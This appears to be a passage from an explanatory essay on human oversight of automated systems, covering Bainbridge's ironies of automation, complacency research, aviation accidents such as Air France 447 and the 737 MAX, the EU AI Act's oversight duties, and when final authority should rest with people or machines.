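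The software in this case was a simple matching program, so the problem was not specific to AI. A doctor was formally in the loop for every denial, but 1.2 seconds is too short to open a patient's file, let alone assess it. A denial might still have been correct, since the software could have applied the insurer's rules accurately, but the doctor's signature was almost no evidence of whether it was.

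### Green's argument against oversight rules

Many governments rely on human review to make their use of algorithms safe. Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that rely on such review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that they assume without examination that "people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making", and that the evidence is against this assumption.

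Workload is part of the reason. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025). But a lighter workload would not necessarily solve the problem. Solove and Matsumi (2024), two legal scholars, also concluded that people often perform badly when they review the output of algorithms. They added that automated decisions tend to rely on what is easy to count and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. A reviewer could in principle restore the missing considerations, but would have to find them outside the algorithm's output.

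Green also objected to the incentives that human review rules create. If a law lets an agency use a questionable algorithm as long as a person reviews the results, the agency can appoint a reviewer and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green called this a loophole that lets agencies "shirk accountability" for the harm a poor algorithm does. The rule can then leave the public worse off than no rule would, because without the promise of human review the agency might have had to defend the algorithm itself.

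The two claims need different evidence. Experiments can test how well people review algorithms, and a good result in one setting would weaken the first claim for that setting. The second claim could remain true even if reviewers caught a fair number of errors, because the agency could still blame them for the ones they missed. A survey of policy documents is not enough to establish how often agencies do this, which would require studying what they adopt and whom they blame.

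Green proposed that agencies, instead of simply removing the reviewers, should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their planned human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the justification before the agency adopted the system. This shifts the burden of proof to the agency. If a government office had proposed Cigna's arrangement, it would have had to justify the system and show that its oversight worked before the first denial.

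### Whether decision systems have a loop

Wilson and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop". In a control loop, sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to the machinery, and the sensors then pick up the effect. They argue that decision systems lack this return path, because information comes in from many sources and a decision goes out, but its result does not routinely flow back. They call the use of the phrase to make such systems look safe "humanwashing", by analogy with companies that exaggerate their concern for the environment.

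The operator in McRuer's experiments could see the error at every moment and learn from it. Without that feedback, an official who wrongly refuses a loan may never find out and could repeat the mistake for years, because an applicant who receives no money has no chance to repay it.

But the return path is missing only because nobody has built it. An insurer can track which denials patients overturn on appeal, and a bank can approve a few applications it would normally refuse and see who repays. In Herrmann's example, software warns a plant operator that a pump is about to fail. If a spare pump is ready, the operator can ignore the warning to see whether it was right. That closes a loop, but it would be reckless where the failure could hurt someone. Wilson and colleagues accept that a loop exists when people give feedback to a system that is still learning, but they point out that this feedback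 is for improving the system and does not provide oversight.

European law gives companies another reason to use the phrase. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so a company may hope to escape the restriction by adding a reviewer. Wilson and colleagues note that Britain's data protection regulator insists on meaningful human input, but they find that academic papers and suppliers' promotional material rarely explain how to achieve it. They suggest asking what effect the person has on the decisions and what evidence supports that answer. A reader who rejects the argument about metaphors could still put those questions to any company that advertises a human in the loop.

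### Evidence that review can work

Reviewers sometimes catch a machine's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused the system to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

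This is good evidence because the decisions were real and the staff did not know that researchers would later compare the scores with the correct ones. It shows that Green's first claim does not hold everywhere. The staff had an advantage over the official with 2,000 claims, because they knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not take into account. But the study covers one tool in one county. The result is also modest, since staff were less likely to follow a wrong score but could still have followed many of them.

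This result, like the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected, suggests that reviewers are most likely to help when they have skills or information the machine lacks. Designers can arrange this by giving reviewers a separate source of information.

Herrmann proposes that reviewers have an interface that shows the parts of the process that matter, sets out the available ways of intervening, and lets people start, finish and undo an intervention easily. Herrmann also argues that interventions should be temporary, so that nobody forgets to switch the automation back on, and exceptional, because an AI system that people must correct repeatedly needs reconfiguring or replacing. *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025), a review of 58 publications connected with the EU's AI law, likewise found that people need to understand the system and receive clear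 feedback before they can take control properly. These design proposals are sensible, but neither work measured how many more errors people catch when a system follows them.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, turned human oversight into a legal duty for systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

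- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Most of this puts people on the loop, without requiring them to approve each decision. Herrmann notes that earlier EU guidelines accepted that intervention in every decision cycle may be neither possible nor desirable. Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, and puts humans in the loop in the strict sense. With some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

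The Act supplies some of the conditions a usable principle needs. Its list of high-risk uses identifies the tasks, and Article 26 covers the person by requiring organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But Article 14 does not specify how much time a reviewer must have for each case or what share of errors they must catch. A court or regulator might conclude that 14.4 seconds per case is not effective oversight, but an agency could not calculate the permitted review rate from the text.

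The dates have also been uncertain. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and 2 August 2027 for those built into products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these obligations to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Anyone who needs a compliance date should therefore check the current version of the law.

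An organization can set its own standards for reviewers' time and results without waiting for a court. Airport security software, for example, inserts pictures of fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether screeners notice them. A benefits agency could similarly plant 50 claims with known faults among each month's cases and require its reviewers to find at least 45, a test that anyone who approved every claim would fail. These numbers are illustrative, and the right ones would depend on how much harm a missed error could do. If reviewers fell short, the agency could give them fewer cases or better information and test them again.

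## Making the human a supervisor

An official who reviews benefit claims has a steady supply of cases, but the supervisor of an automatic process may see nothing go wrong for months. Sheridan's list includes the principle of making the operator a supervisor of this kind, who sets goals and steps in when something fails. Sheridan divided the job into six functions, which an airline pilot's work can illustrate:

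1. Planning: choosing a route that avoids a storm
2. Programming: entering the route into the flight computer
3. Monitoring: checking that the aircraft follows it
4. Diagnosing: working out why the aircraft has begun to drift off course
5. Intervening: correcting the entry or flying by hand
6. Learning: remembering what went wrong for the next flight

A driver who steers by hand practices the whole job on every trip. A supervisor plans and programs on ordinary days, but diagnoses and intervenes only when there is a problem. Most objections to supervision concern diagnosis and intervention.

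### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can expand rather than eliminate the problems with its human operators. Under leftover allocation, the operator keeps the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. At that point something is probably wrong with the process, and controlling it will take unusual actions. The operator therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

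Automation tends to reduce the operator's skill. Experienced operators move a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. Without practice, people lose their sense of how large a correction to make and when, so an operator who has only watched for years may handle the controls like a beginner. They may also misread how the process responds, because an odd movement could come from a fault or from their own poor correction.

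Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a supervisor who must act at once has only minimal information.

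Monitoring is difficult too. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies showing that even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can take over this task, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The control system can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

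If a company installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than people, even a perfectly attentive operator cannot check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, using the same judgment that the company considered inadequate. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

That conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. A passenger who could not calculate a landing path can still see that the aircraft is not lined up with the runway. The conclusion applies best where people cannot tell a wrong decision from a right one until harm has occurred.

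### How rarely an operator meets a failure

Operators who supervise reliable automation get little practice handling its failures. Suppose a plant's automation fails once every 2,000 hours, and each operator works 1,600 hours a year. An operator will face 0.8 failures a year on average. If failures occur at random, about 45 percent of operators will face none in a given year. If there are five equally common kinds of failure, an operator will face each kind about once every six years.

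Better automation reduces this practice further, but the plant may still become safer. Suppose the automation fails once every 2,000 hours and operators recover from 95 percent of failures, so one failure every 40,000 hours goes uncorrected. Engineers then improve the automation so that it fails once every 10,000 hours. The operators now get a fifth of the practice, but the plant is safer as long as they recover from more than 75 percent of failures.

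Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Her argument does not show that a plant should have less automation. Whether an improvement in the automation is worth having depends on how much worse people become at detecting failures and recovering from them.

### Experiments on reliable automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a desktop flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed either high or low in some conditions and alternated between low and high every ten minutes in others.

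After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures if its reliability was constant. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability was constant. People were evidently able to watch for failures, but with other work to do, they seem to have paid less attention to a system that behaved consistently. That is a reasonable way to divide attention as long as the system works. The sessions were too short to show what happens over an eight-hour shift, and failures must have been far more common than on a real aircraft.

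*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice cannot overcome it. Some people are more prone to it than others. In an experiment with 40 students described in *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire did worse at both monitoring and manual tracking. In another experiment in Gawron's review, a third of the pilots kept using an automatic aid throughout a period when it was failing.

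A supervisor who notices a failure must still decide what to do. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, and then made the program fail. People took longer to decide after the failure if they had lower situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The amount of control they had kept over the task strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

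Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had switched from working through the task to passively receiving answers. This is an example of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people intervene more slowly and less well after the machine has been in control. If their explanation is right, a better display will only partly solve the problem, because the operator also needs to make some of the decisions.

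### Whether more automation makes failures worse

By 2014 there were enough experiments of this kind to combine. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues look back on their meta-analysis of 18 studies that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They were testing whether a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

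The meta-analysis ranked the degrees of automation within each study and correlated that ranking with the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 means the two rankings match exactly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Result | Studies | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
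| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These averages support the prediction, although the workload result could be due to chance. However, rank correlations measure only how consistently results move in one direction, not how far they move. Engineers at the plant in the example need to know whether operators' recovery rate would fall from 95 percent to 90 percent or to 60 percent, and they could not work that out from the −0.34.

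The loss after a failure seemed much greater, at −0.90, when studies compared automation that only analyzes information with automation that also selects the action. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation and would be a reason to let people keep choosing the action, but only two of the six studies that made this comparison measured performance after a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), objected that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about complex workplaces, because only four of the 18 studies used participants who were not students. Of these four, only a study of air traffic controllers measured performance after the automation failed, and it found no relationship between that performance and the degree of automation.

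Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, with different degrees of help from a computerized system. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.

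Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The failure was a valve that did not close, while the computerized system kept working. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect. Operators also reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Even so, Wickens and colleagues accepted that nobody yet knew whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex workplaces.

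The criticism about the valve is convincing, but it also shows that researchers are asking two different questions. A supervisor has to deal with broken equipment as well as broken automation. When equipment breaks, automation that still works may well help. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues simulated a complex control job and found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, during disruptions as well as normal running. The evidence that automation makes recovery harder comes from cases where the automation itself fails, and mostly from studies of students. Designers should therefore test both kinds of failure with the people who will do the job.

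### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 shows what can happen when automation stops working and the crew has to take over. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic at night, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The captain was resting, and the two copilots had to fly by hand.

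The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to keep it flying. Correct speed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

Much of this resembles Bainbridge's account. The pilots had to take over without warning when the information was at its worst. The French accident investigators found that neither copilot had trained for manual flying or unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Routine flights would not have given them that practice, because the autopilot normally flies an airliner in cruise.

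The accident does not show that less automation would have been safer, though. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely. The stall warning was also confusing, because it stopped when the measured speed became very low and could restart when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Better training, a clearer warning or probes that resisted ice might each have prevented the crash without changing the pilots' role as supervisors.

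### Drivers who supervise their cars

A pilot in cruise usually has some height and time to spare when automation hands back control, but a driver may have only seconds. Researchers have studied the handover from car to driver intensively. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites a review that had already found 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from cars that let them stop watching the road.

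According to data that Schwarz cites in a paper for a vehicle safety conference, drivers who take over from a highly automated car may need about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to drive steadily. At 120 kilometers an hour, a car travels 500 meters in 15 seconds and 1.3 kilometers in 40. A driver can grab the wheel or brake much sooner, but may do so before understanding the traffic. Takeover times therefore mean little unless the researcher specifies what counts as having taken over.

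Partly automated cars steer and control their speed, but the driver has to keep watching and remains responsible. If the car fails to detect a hazard, it cannot warn the driver, so the driver has to notice the hazard as well as respond to it.

*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared the systems that seven manufacturers sold around 2017. Most judged the driver's attention from the steering wheel or the car's position in its lane, and only Cadillac's used a camera facing the driver. Tesla's system gave increasingly urgent warnings if it detected no hands on the wheel, and began to slow the car about 30 seconds after the first warning. At 120 kilometers an hour, the car would have covered a kilometer by then. By 2022, several models from other makers had cameras that checked whether drivers were watching the road. Gaze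 is a more direct measure of attention than a hand on the wheel, although a driver can look at the road without taking much in.

Supervising a car does not always make drivers less attentive. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. In some studies drivers glanced away from the road much more often, but results were inconsistent on whether partial automation changed their workload at all. De Winter and colleagues note that automation has improved situation awareness in some experiments, especially when drivers had a reason to stay attentive. They suggest that drivers who do not have to steer have more capacity to look around. Manufacturers, however, have to rely on drivers having a reason to stay attentive through years of uneventful commuting, not just for an hour in an experiment.

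Cabrall and colleagues sorted the possible remedies into six groups, including better training, shorter periods of supervision and displays that support drivers' understanding. The most direct remedy was to abolish the supervisor's role by not selling cars that need constant supervision. Fewer than about 5 percent of the studies they surveyed recommended anything like this. We can't judge the idea by that proportion, since researchers who study supervision may take the role for granted.

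### People who supervise AI agents

People now also supervise AI agents, programs that carry out office or programming tasks over many steps. The commentary *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) says that generative AI can gather information, analyze it, choose an action and specify it, all at once. It argues that researchers established the classic effects of automation only with trained operators doing bounded tasks, so nobody knows whether the effects will be weaker, stronger or different for the general public.

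That is a reasonable warning about the tasks, but the difference between the people may be smaller than it sounds. Many of the "trained operators" in the classic experiments were students who had just learned a laboratory task. A larger difference may be how often the automation fails. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 2 percent of its tasks, and its supervisor reviews 40 tasks a day. The supervisor would encounter about four mistakes in a five-day week, which is plenty of practice. At 0.02 percent, the supervisor would encounter about two a year and be in much the same position as the plant operator.

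Speed is a problem at either error rate. Bainbridge argued that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. An agent that changes 50 files in ten minutes does not meet that condition. But software, unlike an aircraft, can often wait for a person. A company can have the agent work on a copy, test the result and restore the old version if something is wrong. Payments, deletions and messages to customers are harder to undo, so an agent should stop and wait for approval before these steps.

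### When direct control is better

Sheridan objected to this principle because direct manual control may be best for many tasks. Bainbridge describes experiments by Ephrath and Young that make this objection more specific. When people had a single loop to control, overall performance was better with manual control. In a cockpit simulator, where they had many things to do at once, it was better with an autopilot. In another study, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

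Manual control can also help people notice faults. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), by Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected system failures better while controlling the system by hand than while monitoring automation. Direct control is therefore a serious option when the operator has one main task, the process is slow enough for a person to control, and a missed fault would do a lot of damage.

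Shared control is an option between driving and supervising, in which the person and the automation act on the same task at the same time. For example, a steering wheel can push gently toward the center of the lane while the driver holds it and can resist. De Winter and his two coauthors started with opposing views on shared control, but came to agree that it works better in moderately complex surroundings and that handing the whole task back and forth works better in simple ones. Their conclusion is an informed judgment, since they found only a few studies that compared the two directly.

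### Time, practice and the rate of failure

Whether supervision is a good role for a person depends first on how long the process can wait. Bainbridge's advice amounts to a rule for each case:

| After a failure | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|
| Stopping the process is simple and cheap | Shut it down automatically |
| The process can be left for several minutes | Let the operator work out what is wrong and act |
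| There is less time, but more than a few seconds | Drill the operator in set responses and automate any steps that will not fit |
| There are only a few seconds and no earlier warning | Use a reliable automatic response |

Bainbridge advised against building a process if its fastest failures would have unacceptable consequences and no reliable automatic response to them exists. The time allowed for a response also has to be long enough for the slower operators. A designer should let hours pass without incident, then measure how long these operators take to notice a fault, understand it and stabilize the process. A test in which everyone expects a fault will give times that are too short.

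Operators rarely meet failures, so they need to practice handling them. In the earlier example, an operator encountered each of the five kinds of failure about once in six years. A simulator session every two months that covered all five would give the operator six encounters with each kind a year. Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift. A simple simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need practice in solving unfamiliar problems.

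The rate of failure is the hardest condition to arrange, because a company cannot make its automation fail more often just to keep people alert. Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting it. Unannounced test signals can stand in for some of the missing failures, if they cannot cause harm or hide a real fault. Giving supervisors other work may reduce boredom, but people in the 1993 experiment missed failures when they had other tasks. Giving them decisions to make about the process they are watching would probably be better.

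A plant could combine these conditions by running 100 unannounced drills a year, late in quiet shifts, and requiring crews to stabilize the process within the available time in at least 95 of them. The numbers would have to depend on how serious a failure would be. If crews fell short, the plant could train them more often, slow the process down or add an automatic shutdown. A carmaker could put ordinary owners through a similar test on a closed track after an hour of uneventful automated driving. If too many of them failed to notice a stopped truck in time to brake, clearer instructions in the manual would probably not make them good supervisors.

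## Leaving the final say with the human

Sheridan's list includes keeping the operator as final authority, which means the operator's decision prevails in a disagreement with the automation. Sheridan objected that this is not always safest. Billings defended the principle mainly on grounds of fairness, so accident counts alone are not enough to judge it.

### From responsibility to authority

In the 1990s, air traffic researchers were planning for "free flight", in which aircraft would choose their own routes. They accepted that controllers would miss some conflicts between random routes and would have to rely on automation to find them. Dekker, in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, recalls how Billings, then his employer, objected that controllers would still take the blame for a collision. The argument runs:

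1. The operator is responsible for the result.
2. Nobody can fairly be held responsible for something over which they lack authority.
3. So the operator must have authority.

The argument shows that responsibility and authority belong together, but not who should have them. Its conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that the operator should remain responsible. Without that premise, a company could meet the demand for fairness by taking over the blame along with the authority. Safety also plays no part in the argument, so its requirement would be met even if the operator overruled a better machine and caused more accidents.

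### Whether responsibility can move

Legislators can change who is legally responsible. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat will generally not be liable for how an authorized car drives while it is driving itself. The company behind the self-driving system will be responsible instead. The person will still have some duties, such as taking over when the car gives proper notice.

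Moving responsibility to a company puts pressure on the people who can change the design. But a company may treat damages as a business cost, and it may be hard to prove which of its many decisions caused an accident. A pilot also has a personal reason to be careful, since pilots are usually killed in the crashes they cause.

Operators can also have a formal duty without much influence. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish role responsibility, a person's assigned duty, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the outcome. The two can differ because the operator lacks authority, the system is too opaque to control, or chance leaves the operator's actions with little effect. Such an operator can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a system's failure as the front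 of a car absorbs an impact.

Douer and Meyer use information theory to measure a person's causal responsibility for an outcome. Their measure is roughly the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once you know everything the automation did. Suppose software recommends approving half of all applications, and an official overrides a random 1 percent of its recommended approvals and 1 percent of its recommended rejections. The official's responsibility is then about 8 percent. An official who ignored the software and decided by coin toss would have 100 percent responsibility, so the measure shows how much influence a person has but not whether they use it well.

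### Authority without knowledge or time

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS that could lower the nose automatically. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to the Indonesian accident report, the captain raised the nose with the electric trim switches more than 20 times, and MCAS kept lowering it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

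The pilots had a way to override MCAS, using two cockpit switches that cut power to the motor it controlled. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they used the switches and landed safely. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, and the investigators found that Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond to a fault were wrong.

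By March 2019, pilots knew about MCAS. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 cut power to the electric trim, but they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air at high speed. The electric trim was evidently back on when MCAS lowered the nose for the last time, and the crash killed 157 people. American and French investigators thought the Ethiopian report gave too little attention to the crew's actions, which included leaving the engines at takeoff thrust.

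Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, cite these crashes to support a rule they call "Defer to People". They argue that users are responsible for a system's outputs and so must be able to take full control of it. They drew their rules from a review of 120 articles and revised them after two groups of practitioners tried them. That process can show whether designers understand a rule, but not whether following it prevents accidents. They call for further testing.

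The crashes support a rule with specific, testable requirements rather than a general promise that the pilot is in charge. Both captains had full legal authority, and both cockpits had the cutoff switches, but the crews lacked knowledge of the system, time to diagnose it or the strength to turn the trim wheel. Boeing's redesign has properties that an engineer can test: it compares two sensors, lets MCAS act only once for each event, and keeps its movements small enough for pilots to counter with the control column.

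Pilots also need to be able to override the automation by doing what comes naturally. Inagaki describes the crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in 1994, after a pilot accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The pilot wanted to keep descending and pushed on the controls, but did not follow the correct procedure for canceling the mode. The autopilot treated the push as a disturbance and applied a stronger command to climb. The pilot pushed harder, and the two worked against each other until the crew lost control, although either one alone could probably have flown the aircraft safely.

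### A pilot who intends to crash

In March 2015, the copilot of Germanwings flight 9525 used his control of an Airbus A320 to kill all 150 people on board. He waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. According to the French investigators' report, the captain tried to break down the door while controllers called repeatedly without an answer. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the Alps about ten minutes after the descent began.

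The captain had the legal authority but could not use it. Airlines had reinforced cockpit doors after the hijackings of September 2001, and a person inside could block the emergency entry code, so whoever was in the cockpit had the final say.

An automatic terrain-avoidance system might have saved the aircraft if the copilot had been unable to switch it off. But then pilots on other flights could not switch it off either, even when its sensors failed. European regulators first responded by recommending that two authorized people remain in the cockpit at all times. The second person limits the pilot's authority, which avoids a choice between trusting a lone pilot and trusting a machine.

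### Two people and two machines

The principle doesn't specify who has the final say when people disagree. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was working at two stations while maintenance limited what his equipment could do. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision avoidance system issued an instruction to climb.

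The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, while the 757's crew followed their own collision avoidance system, which told them to descend. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people. The controller did not know what either system had advised. The German investigators also found the international rules on conflicts between a controller and a collision avoidance system incomplete and partly contradictory.

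The two collision avoidance systems had coordinated their advice so that one aircraft would climb while the other descended. Each crew could rely on its advice only if the other crew complied. A pilot who follows their own judgment instead can make the advice to the other aircraft dangerous. International rules now tell pilots to follow the system's advice over a controller's conflicting instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

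Inagaki noted that the advice is sometimes unnecessary, and that pilots may still disregard it when they are certain it is wrong. But the crew at Überlingen could not have been certain of that at night, with a controller urging them to descend. In such a case, a controller's instruction is not enough reason to refuse the advice, because the controller can't see what the system has advised.

### Limits on what a pilot can do

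Some airliners restrict the pilot's authority on every flight. Their computers provide envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within set limits of speed, angle and load. In normal operation, an Airbus A320 will not exceed a load of about 2.5 times the force of gravity, however hard the pilot pulls back on the stick. The Boeing 777 makes the controls heavier near its limits, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed those limits.

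Flight 1549, which ditched in the Hudson River, shows a benefit of firm limits. American investigators found that envelope protection let the captain pull the stick fully back in the last moments without stalling. But they also found that another feature of the same control system weakened his attempt to raise the nose just before the aircraft hit the water.

On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, false data on the wing's angle led an Airbus A330's automatic protection to push the nose down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. The captain pulled back on the stick, but this seemed to have no effect at first. Supporters of limits that pilots can exceed also cite a China Airlines 747 that fell out of control in 1985. Its crew recovered with loads of about five times gravity and landed the damaged aircraft, although nobody can show that a gentler recovery would have failed.

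The cases show that a firm limit helps when the pilot is mistaken and the sensors are right, and does harm when the sensors are wrong. But a handful of accidents cannot show which policy is safer overall, because airliners of both kinds rarely crash and differ in many other ways.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft prevents some crashes while preserving the pilot's authority. The system Inagaki described takes over only if the pilot does not respond to a warning. For the version in the American F-16, engineers gave first priority to avoiding harm, second to staying out of the pilot's way and third to preventing collisions. It therefore acts only at about the last moment when recovery is possible, and the pilot can cancel the maneuver. In 2016, it saved a student pilot over Arizona who had passed out in a hard turn. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten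 pilots.

This system requires a distinction between a pilot who disagrees with the automation and one who doesn't respond. An unconscious pilot has not decided to hit the ground, so the automation is not overruling anyone. Inagaki's reading of the principle rules out such a system, but the system is compatible with final authority if that means the person's decision prevails when there is one.

Automation can also finish carrying out a decision that a pilot has already made. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, applied full thrust to avoid terrain but left the speed brakes extended. Inagaki argued that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. A pilot is unlikely to want full thrust and speed brakes together, so retracting the brakes would have served the crew's latest intention.

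### Inagaki's case for shifting authority

Inagaki argued that authority should move between person and computer as the situation changes. One reason, which he took from Rouse, is that people most need help when they have the least attention to spare to ask for it. Someone with enough time to instruct and supervise an aid could probably manage without one.

Laboratory results on who should start the automation are mixed. In one experiment, people managed resources more efficiently when they chose when to hand over a tracking task. In others, automatic handover worked better when the workload could change abruptly, and tired people were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to use it. So it may be better to let the person decide when the work is steady, but not in a sudden emergency.

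Inagaki analyzed the choice mathematically for an engine failure during takeoff. Each takeoff has a decision speed, V1, which depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight and runway length. The crew is supposed to stop if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise to continue the takeoff and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide, and begin to slow the aircraft. At 150 knots, an aircraft covers about 154 meters in two seconds, so a correct decision to stop can come too late.

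The model allows for false alerts and for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate. It compares the expected loss from leaving the decision to the pilot with the loss from giving it to the computer, once an alert has sounded. Inagaki proved that, under these assumptions, neither should always have the authority:

| Speed when the alert sounds | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot |
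| Between these speeds | It depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, when the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has failed | The computer |

Far below V1, a pilot has enough runway left to decide slowly whether to abort the takeoff, but close to V1, hesitating can be worse than promptly aborting or continuing.

A better display would reduce the need for this shift. The pilot has to interpret the message "Engine failure", because the right response is to stop the takeoff before V1 and continue it after. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. When he, Takae and Moray tested the idea, improving the display alone led to less accurate decisions than letting authority pass between person and computer.

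The proof is only as good as its estimates of the computer's reliability and the harm each mistake would do. An engine failure can resemble a burst tire or a bird strike, and the computer, like the pilot, would have to tell them apart. Giving the decision to the computer could also create a new danger if it began to brake just as the pilot had decided to take off. The crew would need to know before the aircraft started to roll the speed at which the computer would take over the decision.

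People can keep a form of final say by choosing the rule in advance. Inagaki describes the Aegis naval defense system, which can leave the crew in full control, prepare a weapon and wait for someone to press the fire button, or respond to an attack by itself when a person would be too slow. A crew that selects the automatic mode no longer decides on each shot but still decides when such shots are allowed. This gives the crew real authority if it can foresee the situations in which the system will act.

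### The off-switch game

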